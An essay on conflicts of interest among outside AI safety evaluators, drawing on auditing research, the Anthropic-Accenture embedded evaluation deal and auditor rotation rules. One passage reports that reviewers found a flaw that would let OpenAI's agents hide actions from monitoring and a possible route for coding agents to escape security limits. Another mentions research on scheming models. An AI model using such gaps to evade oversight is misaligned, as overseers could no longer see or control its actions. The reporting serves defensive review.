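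Two pieces of evidence suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy contributed to the new system's results. Pollution readings in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else may have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a recent back-check.

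Under Gujarat's old system, clients chose and paid their auditors, fees were low, and there was almost no checking. The experiment showed that this combination produced very unreliable reports, and that replacing all of it at once removed most of the false ones. It therefore does not prove that payment by the client corrupts an audit, and a reform that changed only who paid might have done much less.

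### Bias in auditors who mean to be honest

Auditors who invent readings do so knowingly, but an AI evaluator is more likely to face a question with no clear answer, such as whether a model that completed half of a dangerous task has crossed a threshold. Accountants often face such questions too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five of them to 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm. In each case, a company had proposed a way of presenting its accounts, and the accounting rules did not settle whether it was acceptable. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor.

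The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The gap is modest, but none of the auditors were paid by the imaginary client or could hope for another contract. When asked what the correct figures would be, those working for the company gave answers somewhat more favorable to it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

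The participants may have been unusually careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. The gap might be larger among auditors who are less guarded and have a real client to please. But on a real job, colleagues also review an auditor's work, and the auditor may face a lawsuit over a serious mistake, so the experiment can't show how large the bias is in practice.

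In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether money was the cause. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read about a company that was for sale. The advisers helped their clients prepare to negotiate, then privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to $14 million, the value a panel of professors had suggested. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

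Some advisers had a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for more business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on their private valuations. In a third experiment, getting to know their clients also made no significant difference. But each combination of role and condition had only about nine advisers, so either experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

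Many proposed rules for AI evaluators forbid only pay that depends on the result. These rules remove an obvious temptation, but the bias among advisers on fixed fees suggests that evaluators may still lean towards whoever they work for. The comparison is limited because the advisers had begun by taking a client's side, whereas an evaluator is supposed to be neutral from the start. The experiment with professional auditors is closer to an evaluator's position.

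The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. In the second experiment, buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the wider problem of conflicts of interest compromising professionals, often without their noticing. An evaluator who says that a developer's money has no influence on its work may therefore be sincere but wrong.

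### Whether disclosure corrects the bias

Rules for AI evaluators often require them to disclose conflicts of interest so that readers can allow for any bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount advice enough when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest, and that disclosure can make the advice worse.

The experiment involved 147 university students and six jars of coins. Some students estimated each jar's value after a brief look from about three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimate was high.

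Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $20.16 when the estimators did not know about the conflict, and $24.16 when a notice in large type revealed it. The advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth. Compared with these private estimates, advisers with a conflict exaggerated by $3.32 on average without disclosure and by more than $7 with it.

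The researchers suggest two reasons: advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in later experiments and again concluded that disclosure can hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

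Part of the problem is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and these students' answers still moved strongly towards the suggested figure. Similarly, an evaluator's "low risk" verdict may still influence a reader who knows that the evaluator has a conflict.

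Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) describes other studies in which disclosure worked better. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when people could see how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when people could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

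Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it too easy to tell when an adviser was lying. For example, Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, so anyone who went outside it was plainly dishonest. In the original coin experiment, the range was wide enough for an adviser to claim an honest mistake. Church and Kuang accept that real advisers do not face such certain punishment. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but his point is fair for AI evaluation, where an evaluator who missed something can usually say it used its best judgement.

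In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In AI, where the client is often the developer, competition could instead favour lenient evaluators. The clients in the experiment relied on the advice themselves, so they had reason to prefer an honest adviser.

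Disclosure, like reputation, is most likely to help when readers can later check whether the report was right. They can rarely do this for a claim that a catastrophe is unlikely.

These experiments are still a poor argument for keeping conflicts secret. The students in the coin experiment were anonymous, and a random draw decided who received each adviser's next report. METR and other evaluators publish under their own names, and their readers will remember them. A regulator that learns of a conflict can also ask for a second opinion, which the estimators could not do.

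### Credit ratings and drug trials

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the company issuing the debt often pays for the rating. In a 2011 study of the effects of this arrangement, cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang looked at one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans that banks sell to investors). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

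Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Nobody assigned companies to agencies at random, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The two agencies may have used different methods, although a constant difference in method would not by itself explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake. The companies that brought in the most business may also have been larger or harder to rate. The two studies support the idea that commercial interests affect ratings, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be among AI evaluators.

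Drug trials differ because the manufacturer can shape the result before anyone collects data. If company-funded trials favour the sponsor's drug more often than other trials do, dishonest analysis is only one possible reason. A company may drop its weakest drugs early, so that those it tests are better on average. It may compare its drug with a poor alternative, or measure the outcome on which the drug is likely to do best. It may also leave disappointing trials unpublished. The published record could therefore favour the sponsor even if the researchers who ran each trial were scrupulous.

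A developer has similar opportunities when it sets the terms of an outside evaluation. Checking the accuracy of the published results would not reveal whether the developer had used them. Readers may not know who paid for the evaluation. Cain cites a survey of scientific articles, including medical ones, which found that authors disclosed less than 1% of conflicts of interest.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

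J-PAL thinks it is reasonable to expect similar results from versions of the Gujarat reform in other industries. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors everywhere have poor incentives to tell the truth when the client hires them, but warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several ways that affect how well such a reform would work.

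AI evaluators have far fewer possible clients than the auditors in Gujarat did, so each client matters more to them. An audit team in Gujarat could work for up to 15 plants a year, so it did not need to depend heavily on any one of them. Auditors were lenient anyway, perhaps because a reputation for leniency could attract other plants. On the other hand, the public can watch six AI developers more easily than hundreds of factories. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have stronger reasons to protect their reputations in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets do not produce reliable reports without oversight.

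There are also few AI evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and more volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. They could assign firms by lot because any certified firm could do the work. Only one or two organisations may have the skills and security needed to test an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons. An outside body could still choose between them on merit, because the choice doesn't have to be random to remove the incentive to please the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client. This would suit embedded evaluators, who have to understand a developer's systems before they can judge them.

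A bigger obstacle is the lack of an agreed way to tell whether a finding is correct. The back-checks worked because another team could measure the same pollutants in the same place, typically within about ten days. Someone can repeat a fixed benchmark on an AI model in much the same way. But no instrument can measure whether a red team searched hard enough, or whether the chance of a catastrophe is as low as reported. If evaluators' pay depended on matching a second team's opinion, they might learn to predict that opinion instead of looking for the truth. This makes it more important that nobody knows which part of the Gujarat reform caused the improvement. If most of it came from back-checks and accuracy pay, giving a central fund control over hiring and fees would help AI evaluation much less than the full reform helped in Gujarat.

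Evaluators also need enough time and money to do the work, whoever chooses them. The old fees in Gujarat were too low for a full audit, and the new system raised them. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, and being appointed by a regulator would not in itself have given them more time.

Honest reports may also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could shut a plant or cut off its electricity. In the year before the experiment, almost 10% of the plants had lost their utilities at least once. A developer that faces no comparable penalty has less reason to fix what an evaluator finds.

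The study that traced 519 AI evaluations to their funders shows where the money came from, but not whether it changed the findings. Comparing reports by paid and unpaid evaluators would not settle the question either. Developers give the two groups different risks to examine and different access, so a difference in their findings might have nothing to do with money.

A better experiment would copy the part of the Gujarat study in which the same firms worked under both systems. Each evaluator would examine some models under a contract with the developer and others under a contract with an outside fund, with equal time and access. A separate team would then repeat a sample of the tests. Developers would have to agree to take part, and the experiment would be small, so even with all twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum it would probably detect only a large bias.

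## Consulting firms, specialist contractors and their other ties to developers

The fee for an evaluation may be only a small part of an evaluator's business with a developer. When Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, it already had a business group that sold services built on Anthropic's Claude models. American rules would bar a financial auditor from having such a relationship with a company it audits. Smaller specialists have less to sell, but their staff may own shares that a developer wants to buy, or may hope to work for a developer.

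### The agreement between Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced the agreement on 18 September 2026. Faculty, a British AI company now owned by Accenture, leads the work. It will red-team models, test their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff. Anthropic added that many details were still open.

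Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion or more over five years, but this is not a binding commitment. Anthropic says the money will build capacity "in this area", meaning independent evaluation, while Accenture says it will go towards "AI safety". Accenture's description could cover a good deal of spending that has little to do with evaluators. The figure also doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture, because each company is counting its own investment.

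For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic called for pooled or government funding instead in the same announcement that disclosed this arrangement. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that position to the Advanced AI Framework Anthropic issued in June. Anthropic defends the direct payment by saying, correctly, that no settled funding system exists yet, but a developer that pays its evaluator directly has little reason to speed up a replacement. A fixed date for ending direct payment would make it easier to hold Anthropic to its stated preference.

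Anthropic will also bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic and let it compare practices between companies. But if most developers hired the same firm, its mistakes would affect all of them. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

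Accenture and Anthropic were already close business partners. In December 2025 they set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice for helping large companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and that tens of thousands of the firm's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, making Accenture the tool's largest deployment so far. They also launched a joint product to help chief information officers measure what AI adds to their software teams, and agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing more products.

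An unfavourable evaluation could therefore cost Accenture much more than the evaluation contract. Its clients might hesitate to buy services built around Claude, and might ask why Accenture had recommended it. Accenture would have this reason to be lenient even if the fee were fixed or came from a pooled fund. In their open letter, published on the same day as the agreement, the evaluators asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture seems unlikely to be able to meet that condition.

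Accenture could argue that its other business gives it reasons to be strict. It installs Claude at banks, health companies and public agencies, and would have to answer to them if the model failed. It also knows how businesses use AI day to day, which Anthropic gives as one reason for the partnership. The argument is fair for ordinary failures, such as a model leaking customers' data. It is weaker for the dangers that safety evaluators worry about most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be Accenture's clients.

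Progress since September has been slower than the announcement suggested. On 15 October, almost a month after the announcement, CNA reported that Anthropic was setting up three levels of access for evaluators and that METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic, had the highest. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture had less access than METR.

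### Size, security and technical skill

Accenture has about 799,000 employees, but few of them could test a frontier model. Faculty, which will lead the work, had more than 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*. Faculty also builds AI systems for governments and hospitals, but it is still much bigger than the teams that specialists have placed inside developers. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI.

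Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks such teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Evaluators with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with them. A consulting firm could send more people to read training records, trace decisions and interview staff. This would help most with checking whether the company had followed its own procedures, which takes many hours but doesn't always require rare technical knowledge.

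Small teams can still find serious problems. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for the company's programming agents to escape security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes. These findings would probably not surprise Krell, whose experience of security audits is that two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined.

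Consulting firms have some advantage in security because they routinely handle secrets for clients in defence, finance and health care, and a developer can expect them to have vetted staff and protected networks. But a developer can supply much of the security itself. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building. This is a practical way for a small nonprofit to do sensitive work, although it lets the developer see much of what the evaluators are doing. A consulting firm that works for several developers has to stop its teams from sharing one client's secrets with another.

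Auditing experience also favours large firms, but mainly those that audit company accounts, such as Deloitte. Their staff know how to choose a sample of records and document their evidence so that a colleague can check it. These firms have also long tracked which clients they may not serve. Accenture, a consulting firm, does not audit company accounts, so it would have to build these habits or hire people who have them.

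Public records of frontier model testing mention specialists more often than consulting firms. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR and the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, as examples of the company's outside evaluators. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the same three, along with Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). Both lists give only examples, so a consulting firm may have done work that neither mentions.

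Faculty is the main exception among the consultants. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI to assess the baseline safety of general-purpose models, according to CX Today's *Accenture Acquires Faculty to Scale Safe Enterprise AI*. This suggests that developers and a government institute considered its staff competent, but outsiders can't tell from this what Faculty found or how thoroughly it looked, whereas they can read METR's reports and criticise the methods.

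Other large consultancies are better known as partners and customers of developers than as evaluators. BCG formed an alliance with Anthropic to give BCG's consultants and clients access to Claude 2 (BCG, 2023), and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to its staff. A developer that wanted a large consulting firm with no stake in its products might have few to choose from.

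### How much each kind of evaluator depends on the developer

Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the payments of $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of that revenue, and the firm could easily survive without them.

But the people who write the report work for Faculty. The same $200 million would come to about $500,000 for each of its roughly 400 employees, enough to make Anthropic by far its most important client. A limit on income from one client would therefore work better if it applied to the evaluating unit as well as the parent company. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so he has to think about the technology Accenture sells and uses, including Claude, while Faculty looks for faults in Claude.

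Specialists' financial ties to developers vary a good deal. METR and Transluce both rule out payment from OpenAI for their current work there, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and lends it devices and workspace. Apollo Research generally charges for its work and also promotes its own product, Watcher. If a developer it evaluates became an important customer for such a product, Apollo Research would have the same kind of conflict as Accenture, on a smaller scale.

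Close technical collaboration can also create a conflict. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine the company's control. The earlier work makes Apollo Research unusually well qualified to do this, but a very critical report might reflect badly on methods it had helped to develop or test.

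For most technical questions, a specialist with no other business with the developer is a better choice than a consulting firm, because a larger team cannot make up for a lack of skill. A consulting firm could be most useful for checking procedures across a whole company. Its other dealings with the developer would matter a great deal in that role, because whether a company has broken its own rules often depends on how strictly the evaluator reads them.

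### Why financial auditors may not sell certain services to their clients

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000, and a further $27 million from consulting and other work. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of its Houston office. When partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that fees could reach $100 million a year. One of Andersen's in-house accounting experts had objected to some of Enron's methods. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped the expert from advising on Enron.

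The consulting fees may not have caused Andersen's failure, because the audit fee alone gave the Houston partners a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The other work roughly doubled what they stood to lose. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but the two had separated by the time Enron collapsed, and the fees above went to Andersen.)

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars a public company's auditor from selling that company services such as bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running internal audits. An auditor that did these things would have to check its own work. Auditors may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance. The committee, made up of independent directors, also hires the auditor and sets its pay.

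Separate rules restrict business partnerships between auditors and their clients. In the 1990s, Ernst & Young developed and marketed software with PeopleSoft while it was auditing PeopleSoft's accounts. In 2004, a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred the firm for six months from taking on new public companies as audit clients. The partnership broke the rules whether or not it distorted an audit. Accenture's joint product with Anthropic is a similar arrangement. If the same rules covered AI evaluators, Accenture would probably have to give up either the product or the evaluation.

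### What research on non-audit fees found

Despite these bans, researchers have not established that consulting fees generally make audits worse. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used newly disclosed fee data to study American companies. Those that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to move profit from one year to another. They were also more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. This suggests that their auditors had let them present their results too favourably. But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the results depended on how researchers measured fees and adjusted for companies' performance. They found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence.

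Other studies used more direct signs of a bad audit. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and how likely auditors were to warn that a financially distressed company might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing information systems or running internal audits, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services tended to have fewer restatements.

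Auditors may learn things from their other work that help them spot errors, which could explain the result for tax services. Fear of lawsuits may also have kept most of them honest. None of these studies assigned fees at random, so the result may instead reflect well-run companies buying more tax advice. An average over many companies could also hide cases where auditors bent the rules for a few very large clients, like Enron.

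These findings are a reason not to assume that Accenture's sales of Claude services will corrupt its evaluations, but they are less reassuring about AI evaluators than about accountants. The auditors in these studies worked under detailed accounting standards, and investors could sue them if they ignored a false figure. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, so a lenient judgement is harder to prove wrong. Shared knowledge could still be a benefit, since engineers who use Claude every day probably know some of its faults. But they could describe those faults to an evaluator from another organisation, so Accenture doesn't need to do both jobs.

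### Shares and takeover offers

An evaluator's owners can have a financial interest in pleasing a developer that might buy their company. OpenAI engaged Goodfire in November 2026, having earlier considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz describes. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good by staying separate. The refusal is some evidence that its leaders value their independence, but OpenAI could make another offer. An employee with 0.1% of the shares would receive $5 million from a $5 billion sale, far more than anyone is likely to earn from writing an evaluation report.

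Goodfire may also have a tie to one of OpenAI's main rivals. Its announcement of a $50 million funding round in April 2025 listed Anthropic among the investors. If Anthropic has kept its shares, Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could benefit a part-owner that competes with OpenAI. The holding might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI rather than more lenient, but either bias would make its report less accurate.

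How much these ties matter depends on how people use Goodfire's findings. ITPro reports that the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. A company that hires someone to help debug its training has good reason to want honest answers. The conflict becomes more serious if OpenAI cites Goodfire's published findings as independent evidence that its models are safe.

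A nonprofit such as METR or Transluce has no shareholders who could profit from a takeover. Its staff may still own shares in a developer, particularly if they used to work for one, and these could be worth more than their salaries. A rule that covered only an evaluator's own investments would miss these shares and any that a developer owns in the evaluator. Disclosures therefore need to cover the evaluator's shares in developers, developers' shares in the evaluator, and team members' own holdings.

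### Job moves and OpenAI's rules for embedded staff

People who can test frontier models often learned how by building them. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove many of the best evaluators. A possible future job with a developer is a more serious problem than a past one, because an evaluator can improve their chances of being hired by writing a more favorable report.

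Credit-rating analysts also judge companies that might later hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts who left to work for companies they had rated tended to inflate those companies' ratings before the move. But Kempf (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate. The hope of a job may therefore encourage good work in general while making analysts too generous to the company they want to join. The same could happen in AI, where developers want to hire skilled testers but may dislike harsh reports about themselves.

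Sarbanes-Oxley sets a one-year cooling-off period for auditors who take senior jobs at a client. An audit firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. Because the firm would lose the client, it has a reason to watch where its staff go.

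OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its November pilots. According to Transluce, OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce embeds and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's public summary of its terms does not mention a cooling-off period.

OpenAI's screening helps keep out evaluators with close ties to a competitor. It is a poor safeguard against ties to OpenAI itself, because the company has no obvious reason to reject an evaluator who owns its shares or hopes to work there. Readers would need the evaluator to publish those ties, or an outside body to check them. OpenAI could also use a conflict check to reject a critic, which would be hard to detect unless the evaluator could report the refusal.

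A cooling-off period can also protect either the developer's secrets or the evaluator's judgement. Developers fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and a ban on joining a competitor would address that. To protect the evaluator's judgement, the ban would have to cover jobs and consulting work at the developer whose models they had examined, as well as talks about a future job there. Transluce's first pilot lasts only six weeks, and few researchers would accept a two-year ban on working for OpenAI in return. But a ban that ended before the report came out would achieve very little.

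Even a strict rule on jobs would not cover a case like Goodfire's, where the developer might buy the evaluator. OpenAI could promise not to acquire or invest in an organisation that had assessed it until a fixed period, such as a year, had passed since the last report. OpenAI would lose little if it only wanted an honest assessment, and Goodfire's staff could write their findings without wondering how they might affect the company's sale price.

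## New or returning evaluators

METR has worked with OpenAI repeatedly, from its tests of GPT-4 in early 2023 to the agreement the two signed in November 2026. An evaluator that has worked with a developer for years knows whom to ask and what went wrong last time. It may also keep checking for the same problems out of habit, and it has a relationship with the developer to protect.

Regulators of financial auditors have dealt with this problem through rotation, which replaces the audit firm or the person leading the audit after a fixed number of years. No study appears to compare what new and returning evaluators find in the same AI model, so the evidence comes from factories, medical-device plants and company accounts.

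### What each kind of evaluator brings

A returning evaluator has usually passed the developer's security checks already, and its tools work with the developer's systems. It can also compare a new model with earlier ones it tested, which is how SecureBio could rank GPT-5.6 Sol against earlier models. A new evaluator with different prompts and tools might get a different score from the same model, and readers could wrongly attribute the difference to the model.

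A new evaluator brings its own methods and has no earlier verdict to defend. An evaluator that called a safeguard sound last year would be embarrassed to discover that the safeguard never worked. Newcomers are also harder to prepare for. A developer that knows which tests are coming can tune a model to do well on them, even without meaning to.

A new evaluator's main disadvantage is having less time to test. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Suppose, hypothetically, that setup takes a returning evaluator two of those days and a newcomer eight. The newcomer then has 12 days for testing instead of 18, and must find 50% more problems per day to report as many. In a four-month assessment, with about 85 working days, the newcomer would need to find only about 8% more per day. Short evaluations therefore favour returning evaluators, unless the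 developer completes the security checks and shares its documentation before the 20 days begin.

### Factory audits and device inspections

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5.

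Factories do seem to improve between audits, as a factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first. Short and colleagues accounted for this by comparing audits of the same factory and allowing for the number of earlier audits, so the 4% is in addition to that improvement. The auditing company also said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that returning auditors got the easier visits. The data can't show whether returning auditors overlooked violations or saw them and let them pass.

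Auditors who were familiar with a factory reported modestly fewer violations. The reduction was half as large as the 8% drop when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. General experience had the opposite effect. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though the increase tapered off, and each extra training course was associated with 0.14 more violations.

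If the same is true in AI, a good choice would be an evaluator that has tested many systems but is new to the developer. METR came close to this when it helped find the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring systems, because it had already red-teamed Anthropic's.

An auditor may report few violations because a factory is good or because the auditor is lax. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, avoids this ambiguity by looking at medical device recalls, which Ball describes in Today's Medical Developments as hard to manipulate. It compared 4,767 plant inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants. Inspection results generally predicted recalls well, but became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a plant. The risk of a recall was 21% higher on an investigator's second visit to a plant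 than on the first, and 57% higher on the third.

These investigators worked for the government and had no fee from the plant to lose, so familiarity may weaken an inspection even without a financial conflict of interest. The same could happen to UK AISI or to an evaluator funded by donations. However, the study used past records rather than an experiment, and plants that saw the same investigator three times may have differed from the others in ways the records don't capture. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, estimates that rotating investigators would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. This is a projection, since the study did not test a rotation scheme.

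### Rotation rules for financial auditors

Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews the work must each step down after five consecutive years and stay off that audit for another five. Before the Act, the profession's own rules let a lead partner stay for up to seven years and return after two.

The European Union also requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, or after 20 if they put the contract out to tender, according to *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020). Regulators had first proposed six years. Senior staff within the audit firm must rotate in phases, individually rather than as a whole team, under a rule reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. California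 has used firm rotation outside finance. Short and colleagues note that companies covered by its greenhouse-gas rules had to change emissions verifiers every six years.

Congress considered firm rotation when it wrote Sarbanes-Oxley, but asked GAO, its audit office, to study the idea first. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) reported that the largest American companies had kept the same audit firm for an average of about 22 years. In GAO's survey, about 79% of the larger audit firms and the biggest companies thought changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Nearly all of these audit firms expected the first year to cost over 20% more than later ones. About 59% of the firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients near the end of a term, and accepted that this would make a failed audit more likely.

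GAO concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, and advised waiting to see how the Act's other reforms worked. Most of its figures were forecasts from people with a stake in the answer, since under rotation audit firms would lose old clients and companies would pay more. The firms' admission about moving staff is more persuasive because it describes what they would do and reflects badly on them.

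In 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board again raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Two years later, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring this (Journal of Accountancy's *Bill prohibiting mandatory audit firm rotation passes U.S. House* (2013)). The Senate had not taken up the bill at that point, but the board dropped the idea in early 2014 under political pressure, according to Horton and colleagues. The United States rejected mandatory rotation because of its expected costs and political opposition, without having tried it.

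### What happened when partners and firms changed

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the oversight board on 3,333 clients of six large American audit firms between 2008 and 2014. On most of their measures, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five-year term, and a new partner brought little improvement. Longer terms could still be harmful, because almost nobody in the data stayed beyond five years, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that this limit may be short enough to prevent a decline.

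New audit partners worked more hours in their first year. With large clients, the extra hours came before the change of partner, apparently because the successor was shadowing the outgoing partner. The audit firms seem to have kept quality steady by covering the cost of the new partners' learning themselves.

Changing the whole firm caused more trouble. In the first year after a switch, the new firm worked many more hours for a much lower fee, and the oversight board's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit. The new firm was also more likely to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls. It may have noticed problems that the old firm missed, but the inspectors' findings suggest that the auditors were still learning. Companies that choose to change auditors may also already be in difficulty, so some of the problems may have come from the clients.

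Italy avoids that last complication because its companies have had to change audit firms every nine years since 1975. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. New firms initially offered a discount, then more than recovered it through higher fees. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* describes another Italian study, which found that the stock-market regulator was more likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a company.

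These findings count against firm rotation, but perhaps less than they seem to. An Italian auditor near the end of its nine years cannot win another term, so it has less reason to please the client. The rotation rule itself may therefore cause some of the improvement in later years.

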